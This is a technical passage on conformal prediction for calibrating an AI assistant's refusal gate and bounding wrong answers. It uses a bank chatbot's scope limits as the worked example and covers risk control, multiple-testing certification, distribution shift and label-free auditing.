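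The result for closely related intents conflicts with another in the same paper. In the comparison of thresholds, the linear readout refused 94% of out-of-scope messages from the same banking dataset and only 1.4% of in-scope ones. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps the readout in that comparison was trained on examples of the intents it later had to refuse. If so, a bank could greatly improve its gate by collecting out-of-scope examples that resemble its own customers' questions, but the paper does not establish this.

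When the intents are close together, a question may work better than a refusal. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst and Altmeyer, 2024) uses conformal prediction to select the options for a clarifying question, so that the user's true intent is among them with a chosen probability. The paper also proposes an extension that detects out-of-scope messages.

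The test with newsgroup posts also produced a good AUC and a useless threshold. The distance readout ranked messages better than the linear one did (AUC 0.84 against 0.75), yet none of the out-of-scope messages scored above its threshold. The linear readout placed 40% of them above its threshold, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs.

The rewrites are the most worrying case for customers. A language model had reworded the banking messages without changing the requests, and the distance readout, which measures only how unfamiliar a message looks, refused all 500. The conformal guarantee did not cover these rewrites because they were not exchangeable with the calibration messages. If a tenth of the bank's customers used an AI tool to polish their questions, the distance readout would refuse all 900 of their daily messages and 5% of the other 8,100. That is about 1,300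 wrong refusals a day, or 14.5%, compared with about 520 for the linear readout.

The last test checks for false evidence. For the linear readout, the e-process certified 2% of in-scope streams, above the nominal limit of 1%. That difference is within the variation between runs, although an unlucky threshold would have the same effect.

Li and colleagues point out that they made their streams by shuffling stored messages, while real traffic may change over time or in response to the gate. They also note that the gate's power depends on how well the development examples represent the requests it will have to refuse.

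### Polysemantic Dropout: a score for specialised models

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, propose a refusal score for models fine-tuned for a single field. They expect such a model's answers to be more robust inside its field than outside it. To score a question, they let the model answer it, then switch off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time up to about 30. After each step the model answers again, and GPT-4o judges whether the meaning has changed. The fewer neurons it takes to change the meaning, the higher the refusal score.

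The method computes a score at each of three layers and converts each score into a conformal p-value. It then averages the three p-values and doubles the result. Doubling keeps the limit on false alarms valid however the layers depend on one another. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give 0.04, so a gate with a 5% limit would refuse. Three p-values of 0.04 give 0.08, so the gate would answer, even though each layer alone would have led to a refusal.

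Gupta and colleagues tested EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, a model for mental health. The unfamiliar questions came from a COVID-19 collection and from medical exams:

| Model | AUC, COVID-19 questions | AUC, medical exam questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| EYE-LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| MentaLLaMA | 0.95 | 0.96 |

EYE-LLaMA's false-alarm rate stayed within the limit at every setting from 0 to 50%. MentaLLaMA's rate exceeded the limit at some of the higher settings, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to calibration data that did not represent the training data well.

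The score may partly reflect the format of a question. Answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily than written answers. Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of the questions whose answers changed after 10 neurons or fewer, and 10% of those that needed more than 30. All the exam questions were multiple choice, so their format may explain some of the higher AUC on them.

The method is also slow, since the model may have to answer each question more than a dozen extra times. It would suit the bank poorly too, because the bank's assistant runs on a general model, which would probably give the same answer about the capital of Peru with 30 neurons switched off. The gate would then classify the question as in scope because the answer had not changed.

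## Conformal limits on errors in the answers given

A limit on wrong refusals puts no ceiling on leaks. To limit errors among the requests that the assistant answers, the bank first has to decide what to divide those errors by. At the middle setting the assistant leaks 60 times a day, which gives three different rates:

- Errors per request received: 60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6%
- Errors per answer given, or selective risk: 60 ÷ 8,610 = 0.7%
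- Leaks per out-of-scope request, or leakage rate: 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

A 1% limit would allow 100 leaks a day under the first definition, just under 90 under the second and 10 under the third. The first two definitions also apply to wrong answers to banking questions.

An assistant that refuses everything makes no errors, so it meets any limit on errors per request received. Its leakage rate is also zero, and its selective risk is undefined because it gives no answers. Refusing at random also lowers the first two rates, which is easier to miss. Suppose the bank's assistant has no gate and 10% of its answers are leaks. If it starts refusing half of all messages at random, it gets no better at telling the two kinds of message apart, but errors per request fall from 10% to 5% and the leakage rate falls from 100% to 50%, while selective risk stays at 10%.

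### Conformal risk control

Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors developed conformal risk control, which extends split conformal calibration from refusals to other losses. The loss can be any number from 0 to 1. For errors per request, it is 1 if the assistant answers an out-of-scope message and 0 otherwise. The bank labels n random messages and picks the loosest threshold at which

(total loss on the n messages + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

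With 999 messages and a limit of 1%, the bank may choose the loosest threshold that leaks at most 9 of them. The argument has three steps:

1. Imagine that the bank could include the next message in its sample and choose the loosest threshold with at most 10 leaks in all 1,000. If the messages are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it leaks with probability at most 1%.
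2. The bank's actual threshold is at least as strict as the imagined one, because 9 leaks among 999 messages can become at most 10 when one more arrives.
3. A stricter gate never turns a refusal into a leak, so the probability is still at most 1%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that if the loss is 1 for refusing an in-scope message, the same method gives the split conformal threshold from the previous section. To limit the leakage rate, the bank would apply the formula to out-of-scope messages alone. The limit again holds on average over calibration sets. With fewer than 99 messages, the added 1 is enough to exceed a 1% limit, so the bank would have to refuse everything.

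### Why selective risk breaks the argument

The third step works only if the loss moves in one direction as the gate gets stricter, but selective risk can rise or fall. In the earlier list of five messages, refusing the fourth raised selective risk from 1/4 to 1/3 because it removed a good answer and left the same leak.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds that selective risk is difficult to control because it is a ratio whose denominator, the number of answers, also varies by chance. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) avoids the ratio by assigning a loss to each message. With a 1% limit, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.99, a good answer −0.01 and a refusal 0. The average loss is zero or less exactly when at most 1% of answers are wrong, so 99 good answers offset one wrong answer. But a stricter gate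 can raise the loss on a message from −0.01 to 0 by refusing a good answer, so the paper offers only an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes exact as the calibration set grows without limit.

Other recent work allows a small excess over the limit and bounds its size. With the method in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the bank would choose from a fixed list of thresholds. The possible excess grows only with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the calibration set grows, but the paper proves that no one can remove it without further assumptions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives a general bound in which the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For 1,000 messages, 1/√n is about 3%, which is a lot to add to a 1% limit. The paper also gives a separate result for selective classification, with explicit constants.

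This problem affects older methods too. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) object in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search may miss a valid threshold when the risk can go up as well as down.

### Exact bounds and Learn then Test

Another approach is to test particular thresholds. Suppose the bank fixes a threshold, runs the gate on 300 labelled out-of-scope requests, and sees no leaks. If the true leakage rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the leakage rate is below about 1%. The exact limit, called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is 0.99%. One leak in 300 would raise it to 1.6%, and three leaks to 2.6%.

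The bound applies only to requests like the 300 in the sample. If those were all requests for poems and homework help, the bound doesn't cover requests for mortgage advice, which SCOPE's results suggest are much harder to catch. A random sample of out-of-scope traffic would cover the usual mixture, but the bank would have to label about 3,000 messages to find 300 that are out of scope. Rare kinds of request would still be almost untested. If three of the 300 asked for harmful content and the gate refused all three, the 95% bound on the leakage rate for that kind of request would be 63%.

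The bound also assumes that the bank chose the threshold beforehand. If it tries many and keeps the one that did best, it may be keeping a lucky result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing several hypotheses. For each threshold on a fixed list, the hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds the limit, and the bank certifies only the thresholds for which it can reject this hypothesis. Suppose the limit is a 10% leakage rate and the three settings perform on the 300 requests exactly as they do on the bank's traffic:

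| Setting | Leaks in 300 | 95% upper bound on leakage rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict | 6 | 3.9% |
| Middle | 18 | 8.8% |
| Loose | 60 | 24% |

The simplest correction for testing several thresholds is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of tests. With three thresholds, the bound for the middle one rises to 9.6%, and it still passes. If ten are tested, the same threshold fails because its bound rises to just over 10%.

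Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The bank chooses an order before it looks at the data, tests each setting at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Here it would certify the strict setting, then the middle one, and stop when the loose one fails. The chance of certifying any setting that breaks the limit is still at most 5%, because none can be certified unless the first such setting in the order passes its own 5% test.

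The bank can then use any certified setting, and may pick the cheapest using the same data without another correction. The method also works for selective risk, because it doesn't assume that the risk only rises or only falls as the setting changes. The calibration messages must be independent draws from the same traffic.

### Limits that cannot hold together

The bank may want to limit both errors, for example to 5% false refusals and 2% leakage. None of its three settings achieves this. The middle one leaks too much, and the strict one reaches 2% leakage but refuses 10% of in-scope messages. A threshold between these two can't meet both limits either, because any threshold strict enough to limit leakage to 2% refuses more than 5% of in-scope messages. A single threshold can meet both limits only if the 95th percentile of in-scope scores is lower than the 2nd percentile of out-of-scope scores.

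To solve this problem, the bank needs a better score, looser limits or a third option for the 490 messages a day that only the strict setting refuses. More labelled data would not solve it. Asking a clarifying question about each of these messages would satisfy both limits if the reply always showed whether the message was in scope. Passing them all to staff would break the limit on false refusals, because 450 of them are in scope and would count as false refusals.

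Sometimes the two limits are compatible but the bank has too little data to show it. With limits of 6% on false refusals and 7% on leakage, the middle setting meets both, at 5% and 6%. But 18 leaks in 300 out-of-scope messages give an upper bound of 8.8% on leakage, so the bank could not certify that setting. It would need roughly 1,800 out-of-scope messages for an even chance of passing the leakage test. When no threshold passes, the bank should compare the measured rates with the limits. If the rates are well within the limits, the bank needs more labeled messages. If they exceed the limits, it probably needs a better gate.

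Testing two limits at once needs no extra correction if the bank certifies only settings that pass both tests. To be certified, a setting that breaks one limit would have to pass the test for that limit by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

### Conformal abstention for language models

Research on language models has mostly applied these methods to wrong answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limit errors as a share of all requests received, which allows them to use conformal risk control directly. They score an answer by how many of ten other randomly sampled answers match it. Google's Gemini Pro generates all the answers and is then prompted to count the matches. If there are too few, the system says that it does not know.

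The method was tested on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. On the puzzles, with a 10% limit and 3,200 calibration questions, the assistant answered about 88% of questions and got 8.2% of all questions wrong, or 9.3% of those it answered. A score based on the probability of the answer's words did much worse on the puzzles, where answers can be long, but about as well on TriviaQA.

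Small calibration sets gave erratic results. With 15 questions, the system abstained half the time on average, and with 20, only an eighth of the time. The added 1 in the formula explains much of this difference, because with a 10% limit the formula allows no calibration errors in 15 questions but allows one in 20.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue against limiting errors per request. Anyone can see whether the assistant has answered, so the chance that an answer is correct once it has been given matters instead. Their method lets the deployer choose the answer rate, then calculates a lower bound on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 calibration questions. If it answers only the 500 with the best scores, and it is right on 450 of those, about 90% of its answers should be right.

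The score is calculated from the model's internal activity and measures how strongly stored knowledge changes the answer as it develops. On six datasets of questions, including trivia, science and school mathematics, the researchers varied the answer rate from 10% to 90%, and on average 75% of answers were correct. The other scores they tried gave worse results, but a bank could hardly accept one wrong answer in four. The researchers also assume in their proof that the model's accuracy on the calibration questions is its true accuracy. With 1,000 questions that estimate could easily be off by three percentage points, so the bound is less certain than they suggest.

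Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit selective risk itself. For each threshold they count the answers given and the errors among them, then calculate an upper bound on the error rate. They tested seven open models on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The score was semantic entropy, the measure of varying meaning described earlier. These are some of the TriviaQA results with the exact bound, over 100 random splits of the data:

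| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Answer rate with a 5% limit | Splits with no valid threshold at 5% | Answer rate with a 10% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |

Qwen2.5 14B was more accurate than Llama but answered fewer questions under the 5% limit, presumably because its entropy scores were worse at picking out its errors. Replacing the exact bound with Hoeffding's, which is simpler, left six of the seven models with no valid threshold at 5% in any split. When a model makes no errors in 300 answers, Hoeffding's bound gives an upper limit of 7.1% on its error rate, compared with 0.99% from the exact bound.

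Dong and Shinnou's theorem uses a fixed list of thresholds with Bonferroni's correction, but their algorithm tries every score in the calibration set without correction and continues after a threshold fails. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that procedure stops at the first failure. If it started from the strictest threshold, it would stop at once, because a single correct answer is very little evidence. Even with no errors, it takes 59 answers to bring the exact bound below 5%.

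Average error rates stayed within the limit in nearly all the tests. One exception was Vicuna 13B on CommonsenseQA, which had a valid threshold at the 5% limit in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14, an average of 5.5% of its answers were wrong. The theorem would allow this, because it limits how often the whole procedure goes wrong, and splits with no threshold count as successes. A deployer whose gate barely passes after many attempts therefore has reason to doubt the result.

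Two other methods have guarantees that would help the bank less. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) limits the chance that a set of sampled answers contains no acceptable one. It first uses an exact bound to decide how many answers to sample, then uses conformal risk control to remove doubtful ones. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, allowing a 5% chance of failure at each stage gave a combined limit of 9.75%, and the measured failure rate was 8.4%. The paper also uses CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, and the science test ScienceQA.

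SAFER abstains only when it cannot meet the chosen error limit at all, so in effect it answers either every question or none. With a looser 10% limit at the second stage, Llama's answer sets on TriviaQA contained 5.5 answers on average. A customer who received five possible overdraft fees would still not know which to believe. In the same study, an earlier method that excluded questions the model could not answer from its calibration data had an error rate above 6% in one test with a 3% limit. The bank should therefore keep difficult messages in its calibration set.

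The preprint *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents CAP, in which a learned policy chooses between one answer, a set of answers and abstention. The target is 90% conformal coverage, and the preprint reports 90% to 96% on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, half of them with images. But coverage as defined there includes credit for abstentions that avoid a wrong guess, and the main tables don't give the answer rate, so high coverage could come partly from abstaining often.

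According to the preprint, the training also used test-set results as its reward, which makes those results a poor guide to performance on new questions. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that a learned policy may distort conformal guarantees. The published version adds a guarantee that measured coverage is a reliable estimate of true coverage. A deployer could use this guarantee to judge how well a policy works, but it is weaker than a limit set in advance.

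### The judge of correctness

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open answers usually need an automatic judge, and any guarantee then covers only the errors the judge detects. Dong and Shinnou count a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.6. Such a measure might well treat "the fee is £5" and "the fee is £15" as the same answer.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their judges by hand on 100 pairs of answers from each dataset. On TriviaQA, the judge that counted how many words of the reference appeared in the reply made no mistakes. On the longer answers in Temporal Sequences, it made 13, and a related word-overlap measure made 45. Asking the language model to compare the answers produced 4 mistakes, so they used that method. Since every true error is either caught or missed by the judge, they add an allowance for the judge's mistakes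 to the error rate. For Temporal Sequences the allowance is 5 percentage points, so a 10% limit becomes a 15% limit on true errors.

That allowance is also an average. If 100 checks of the judge's decisions find no mistakes, the expected rate is at most about 1%, but the 95% upper bound is 3%. A bank that wanted to keep wrong answers below 1% would have to check many more than 100 decisions.

Changing the judge can also change which limits look achievable. When Wang and colleagues switched to a measure of shared word sequences, the same weaker models could meet stricter limits on CoQA, where the reference wording appears in the passage. Xu and colleagues combined three automatic judges, which should reduce random mistakes but would not remove mistakes that all three share.

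### Limiting leaks instead of wrong answers

If the loss is "answered out of scope", no one needs a reference answer. Staff label each message according to the bank's rule, and these labels remain valid when the bank changes its model, unlike labels for wrong answers, because a new model makes different mistakes. Staff may still disagree about which messages are in scope. If the model sometimes refuses messages that the gate has let through, a person or a program also has to check the finished replies. The bank can avoid that check by counting every message the gate passes as answered, which can only overstate leakage.

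The scores used for wrong answers would be poor choices for limiting leaks, since Gemini's answers about the capital of Peru would probably agree perfectly. Conformal risk control would still produce a valid limit on leaks, but a strict limit would force the gate to refuse even messages whose answers agree perfectly, and therefore every message.

Leaks also vary in severity more than wrong trivia answers do. Conformal risk control can account for this because the loss can take values between 0 and 1. The bank could divide the earlier illustrative costs by 220, giving harmful content a loss of 1, unqualified advice 0.07 and a poem 0.002. The added 1 in the formula is again a problem, because it now represents one unseen leak of the worst kind. With 999 calibration messages, it adds 0.22 units per message, while the average cost of leaks at the middle setting is only 0.024. The bank would have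 to label more than 9,000 messages to make this allowance as small as the average cost of the leaks.

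## Thresholds under distribution shift

The conformal limits in the last two sections hold only while new messages resemble the calibration messages. The bank's traffic can change in several ways, and each change threatens different limits:

| Change | Limits that can fail | Limits that survive |
|---|---|---|
| More out-of-scope requests of the usual kinds | Leaks per request, selective risk | False-refusal rate, leakage rate |
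| New kinds of out-of-scope request | Leakage rate, leaks per request, selective risk | False-refusal rate |
| New wording or languages among customers | False-refusal rate | Leakage rate |
| A changed purpose | All of them | None |
| A replaced or reconfigured model | Limits on wrong answers, and scope limits if the gate uses the model's own scores | Scope limits if a separate classifier does the scoring |

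The viral post in the earlier example tripled out-of-scope traffic and left the false-refusal rate at 5%. Leaks also tripled, to 180 a day, or 1.5% of all requests, which is above a 1% limit on leaks per request. Updating the odds corrects the probabilities, but the bank will still have to refuse more requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share a system must refuse. If a share μ of answers would be errors with no gate, and at most a share α of the answers given may be errors, that minimum is (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α). With α at 1%, the bank must refuse at least 9% of its normal traffic and 24% of its traffic after the post.

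New kinds of request raise the leakage rate itself. Suppose questions about tax returns replace 200 of the bank's usual 1,000 out-of-scope messages a day, and the gate lets half of the tax questions through. The gate then lets through 148 out-of-scope messages a day instead of 60. The false-refusal rate doesn't change, so customer complaints would not reveal the problem.

The false-refusal rate can exceed its limit when customers use new wording or when the assistant's purpose widens. One of SCOPE's readouts, for example, refused all 500 reworded banking messages. If 300 of the daily out-of-scope messages are about mortgages and the bank adds mortgages to the assistant's job, a gate that still refuses 94% of them makes 282 more wrong refusals a day, which raises the false-refusal rate to 7.9%.

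Changing a model's settings can make a threshold unreliable even if every message stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept eight small models and their test questions fixed and changed only the temperature and numerical precision. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, conformal sets with a 90% target contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% with the worst calibration settings. On another dataset, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. A bank that rents its model may not know that the supplier has changed such a setting.

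### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A refusal by the gate is an event, so if the distribution of in-scope traffic shifts by a distance of 0.03, the chance of a wrong refusal rises by at most 3 percentage points. A 5% limit on wrong refusals then becomes a limit of at most 8%, or 720 wrong refusals a day. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives this bound for conformal limits and notes that it still holds only on average over calibration sets.

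If 3% of the bank's customers start polishing their questions with an AI tool and the gate refuses every polished message, the false-refusal rate rises from 5% to 7.85%, which is close to the worst case. If the new wording doesn't affect the scores, the rate stays at 5%, however different the messages look.

The bank can't measure this distance directly, because almost every message is unique, but it can sometimes set an upper bound. For example, if it knows that at most 3% of in-scope messages come through a new channel and the distribution of the rest is unchanged, the distance is at most 0.03.

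### Weighted conformal prediction

If the bank knows how its traffic has changed, it can reweight its old calibration messages to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration message by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the message is in the new traffic as in the old. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the lowest score at which all higher-scoring calibration messages and the new message together make up no more than 5% of the total weight.

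In the earlier example, 3% of in-scope messages were in Polish, and the gate refused 20% of those and 4.5% of the rest. If the Polish share rises to 12%, the overall false-refusal rate rises to 6.4%. The bank can restore the 5% limit by weighting each Polish calibration message by 4 and each of the others by 0.91. This corrects the average, but the gate still wrongly refuses Polish speakers more often than other customers.

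Tibshirani and colleagues tested a shift on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. It cut conformal coverage from about 90% to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios restored it to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more between trials, because unequal weights leave less information. A common estimate of the effective number of messages is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 999 messages, 30 of them in Polish, this gives about 780. Some guarantees for a single calibration set depend on the largest ratio instead. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) criticises this as wasteful. With a largest ratio of 4, the 999 messages would count as about 250 under those guarantees.

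The method requires a known or accurately estimated ratio, and it assumes that the right label for a given message has not changed. That assumption holds for scope until the bank changes its rule, because scope depends only on the message and the rule. The assumption also lets the bank estimate the ratio from unlabelled logs, because the ratio for in-scope messages differs from the ratio for all traffic only by a constant, which cancels out.

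Weighting calibration messages by a rough ratio of new to old traffic can still give the wrong threshold. If a viral post in Polish brought in many Polish messages from people who weren't customers, weighting by language alone would make the gate too loose. Reweighting also can't help with messages unlike anything in the calibration set, such as questions about a newly launched product, because there are no similar examples to reweight.

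### Favouring recent messages

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use weights that the deployer fixes in advance, without knowing how the traffic will change. They prove that the loss of conformal coverage is at most

Σ wᵢ × dᵢ ÷ (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight on calibration message i and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the messages changes when message i swaps places with the new one. For independent messages, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions those two came from. For one abrupt move of 0.03, this gives a limit of 10.9%, which is looser than the simple 8%.

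The bound is more useful for gradual drift. Suppose the bank labels ten in-scope messages a day, and in-scope traffic shifts by 0.001 a day. The oldest of its 999 calibration messages is then 100 days old. With equal weights, a 5% limit gives a bound of 15%. Giving each message 99% of the weight of the next newer one lowers the bound to 7%, but it also reduces the effective number of messages to about 200, so the realised rate varies more by chance. If the ratio were less than 95%, the new message alone would carry more than 5% of the total weight, and the gate could keep to its limit only by refusing nothing.

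Unlike Tibshirani and colleagues' method, this one keeps its full guarantee if the traffic turns out not to have changed.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A gate can also adjust its threshold as it learns of its mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed limit α with a working level αₜ, which changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

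For the bank, errₜ is 1 if the gate wrongly refused an in-scope message and 0 if it answered. The gate refuses messages that score above all but a share αₜ of the calibration scores. With a 5% limit and Gibbs and Candès's step size of γ = 0.005, five in-scope messages might change the level like this:

| In-scope message | Level before | Level after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answered | 5.000% | 5.025% |
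| Wrongly refused | 5.025% | 4.550% |
| Answered | 4.550% | 4.575% |
| Wrongly refused | 4.575% | 4.100% |
| Answered | 4.100% | 4.125% |

One wrong refusal cancels 19 answers, so the level is steady when the gate refuses 5% of in-scope messages. If the level drops below zero, the gate refuses nothing and the level climbs. If it passes 100%, the gate refuses everything and the level falls. Since the level can't move far outside this range, the total number of wrong refusals stays close to 5% of in-scope messages. After T in-scope messages, the average false-refusal rate is within 191/T of 5%, whatever customers write. That is 2.1 percentage points after one day and 0.2 after ten.

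Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility. A fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive level did not. A larger step makes the threshold adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

A long-run average can still hide a few very bad days. If the gate wrongly refuses 3% of in-scope messages for 27 days, then 23% for the three days after a new card goes on sale, the monthly average is 5%, but 2,070 customers are turned away on each of those three days. Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove in *PromptShift-CRC* that the long-run guarantee comes entirely from the update and holds for any weighting of past messages, so a good average doesn't show that the weighting works. Their method, which favours past prompts similar to the current one, did about as well as plain adaptive inference with a suitable window of recent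 data. DtACI, an existing method, matched or beat their method in most settings.

The update also doesn't account for leaks, the out-of-scope messages that the gate lets through. If customers' new wording makes their messages score like out-of-scope ones, the update loosens the gate's threshold to bring false refusals back to 5%, and leaks increase.

### Refusals without labels

Adaptive conformal inference requires a label for whether each refusal was wrong, and nobody normally labels refused messages. If the bank treats every refusal as correct, each message adds 0.025 percentage points to the level, and the gate refuses everything after 3,800 messages, or about nine hours of traffic. Skipping the refused messages only delays this, because answered messages still raise the level. If the bank treats every refusal as wrong, the gate settles at refusing 5% of all messages. That is 500 a day,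 so the gate answers at least half of each day's 1,000 out-of-scope messages.

Complaints reveal only some false refusals. If half of wrongly refused customers phone the bank and the bank counts only those, a gate adjusted to keep the counted false-refusal rate at 5% settles at a true rate of 10%. The bank could correct for this if the share who phone stayed constant, but customers who write in Polish may be less willing to phone.

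Methods that limit errors among the answers given can work with fewer labels. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes a classifier that receives the true label only when it answers and keeps the threshold unchanged when it abstains. If the threshold becomes so strict that the classifier answers nothing, it will receive no more labels and the threshold will not loosen.

Logged results can also look accurate while hiding errors on the decisions not taken. In simulations of 20,000 rounds, *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) found that ordinary adaptive inference kept coverage almost exactly on target for the logged cases, but coverage for the alternative action got worse as the two groups of cases became less alike. Dividing each observed error by the probability of having taken the action that revealed it corrects for this. The correction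 fails for a gate that always refuses above its threshold, because the probability of answering those requests and observing the result is zero.

Scope has an advantage here, because staff can tell whether a refused message was in scope by reading it in the log.

### Learning from users' ratings

In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) assume that the system's only feedback on an answer is a user's thumbs up or down. Each refusal carries a fixed penalty, and nobody checks whether the refusal was wrong.

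The ExAUL method picks a threshold at random for each question from a grid of 1,000, favouring those that have done well. If the system answers a question with a confidence of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would also have allowed that answer, so one rating updates them all. If it refuses, every threshold above its confidence would also have led to a refusal, and the penalty for refusing is already known. Without this sharing, the method would learn only about the threshold it had picked.

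The guarantee is a bound on regret, the difference between the method's total loss and the loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. The loss penalises both refusals and errors above the limit, but weights errors much more heavily. Lee and colleagues prove that low regret under this loss keeps selective risk near its limit, with an excess that shrinks roughly as 1/√T after T questions, even if the questions change in response to the system's past decisions. But after 30,000 questions, their theorem still allows an excess of 7.5 percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the system answers everything. Bringing this below 1 point takes about 1.7 million questions, nearly six months of the bank's traffic.

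The experimental results were better than the theorem guarantees. When the questions switched from TriviaQA to the harder Natural Questions, ExAUL kept GPT-5.4's selective risk under control, while errors rose sharply in a version without the shared ratings. In a simulated conversation with a 10% limit, selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% without abstention. Language models supplied the ratings in these tests. The model that rated answers for the question sets agreed with people 92% of the time on a sample from Natural Questions.

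When the two question sets were mixed, the overall error rate hid a higher rate on the harder set. With a 10% limit and 40% of questions from the harder set, GPT-5.4's overall selective risk was 8% to 9%. But across the mixtures, about 16% to 21% of its answers on the harder set were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% on the easier one. A bank's assistant could similarly meet its limit if correct answers to easy questions about opening hours offset wrong answers about fraud.

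ExAUL would not control leaks at the bank if customers supplied the ratings, because a customer who asks for a birthday poem and gets a good one will give it a thumbs up.

### Tests on shifted language data

Changing only the order of the questions can make a fixed threshold fail. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged medical exam questions, for example from easy to hard. Thresholds chosen by Learn then Test exceeded a 20% risk limit in all ten runs, while the paper's own method, which monitors its risk as it runs, never did.

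Kotte tested conformal risk control on open models that extracted names, answered questions and classified texts. When the data changed gradually over time, fixed thresholds exceeded the error limit in 60% of settings and adaptive ones in 4%. When the data came from a different dataset on which the model's error rate was above the limit, both kinds failed in 14 of 16 cases. Kotte attributes the adaptive failures to feedback, since the update rule counts every refusal as zero loss. But the rule as printed also makes the system more likely to answer after an error, when it should become less likely to, so this may be part of the cause. A monitor with access to every label certified none of the 16 cases, which was correct.

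*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that choose from a list of options, with Learn then Test thresholds meant to keep errors below 10% of answers. The study ran 27 tests per model on shifted data. For Qwen3 0.6B, errors exceeded the limit in 15 tests with a score based on the model's highest probability, and in 5 with a learned score that also used the number of options. For Qwen3 4B, the counts were 5 and 3. The learned score did better even though both scores had the same kind of certificate.

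The test closest to the bank's problem used Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents, and its results were less encouraging. The 4B model's accuracy was 55%, compared with 91% on familiar tasks. When a simulated stream switched to these questions, the gate answered none of them and so stayed within its limit.

Saeed and colleagues also tested ways to detect a shift. Monitors of confidence and of the model's internal representations caught almost every change of subject, but missed nearly every change in the proportions of familiar topics, since each message still looked normal. Counting the model's predicted labels caught 95% to 99% of those changes after about 36 messages, but raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams.

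### Audits and recalibration

The bank can do the equivalent by counting refusals. Like SCOPE's e-process, the count will show that something has changed, but not what. An extra 270 refusals a day could come from 270 customers using new wording or from 270 more requests for poems, and the bank should respond differently in each case. Staff have to read some of the refused messages to tell which it is.

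A small random sample of refused messages is enough to estimate how many were refused wrongly. At the middle setting, the gate refuses 1,390 messages a day, of which 450 are in scope. If staff label a random 10%, they will find about 45 in-scope messages among 139, and can estimate the day's wrong refusals at 450, give or take 100. If the false-refusal rate rose to 7.85%, the same audit would give an estimate of about 700. At 20 seconds a message, the work takes less than an hour. Leaks are harder to find this way, because a random 139 of the answered messages would contain only about one. Staff can find more by concentrating on answered messages that scored just below the threshold, but should still check some of the rest, since a new kind of leak may have a low score.

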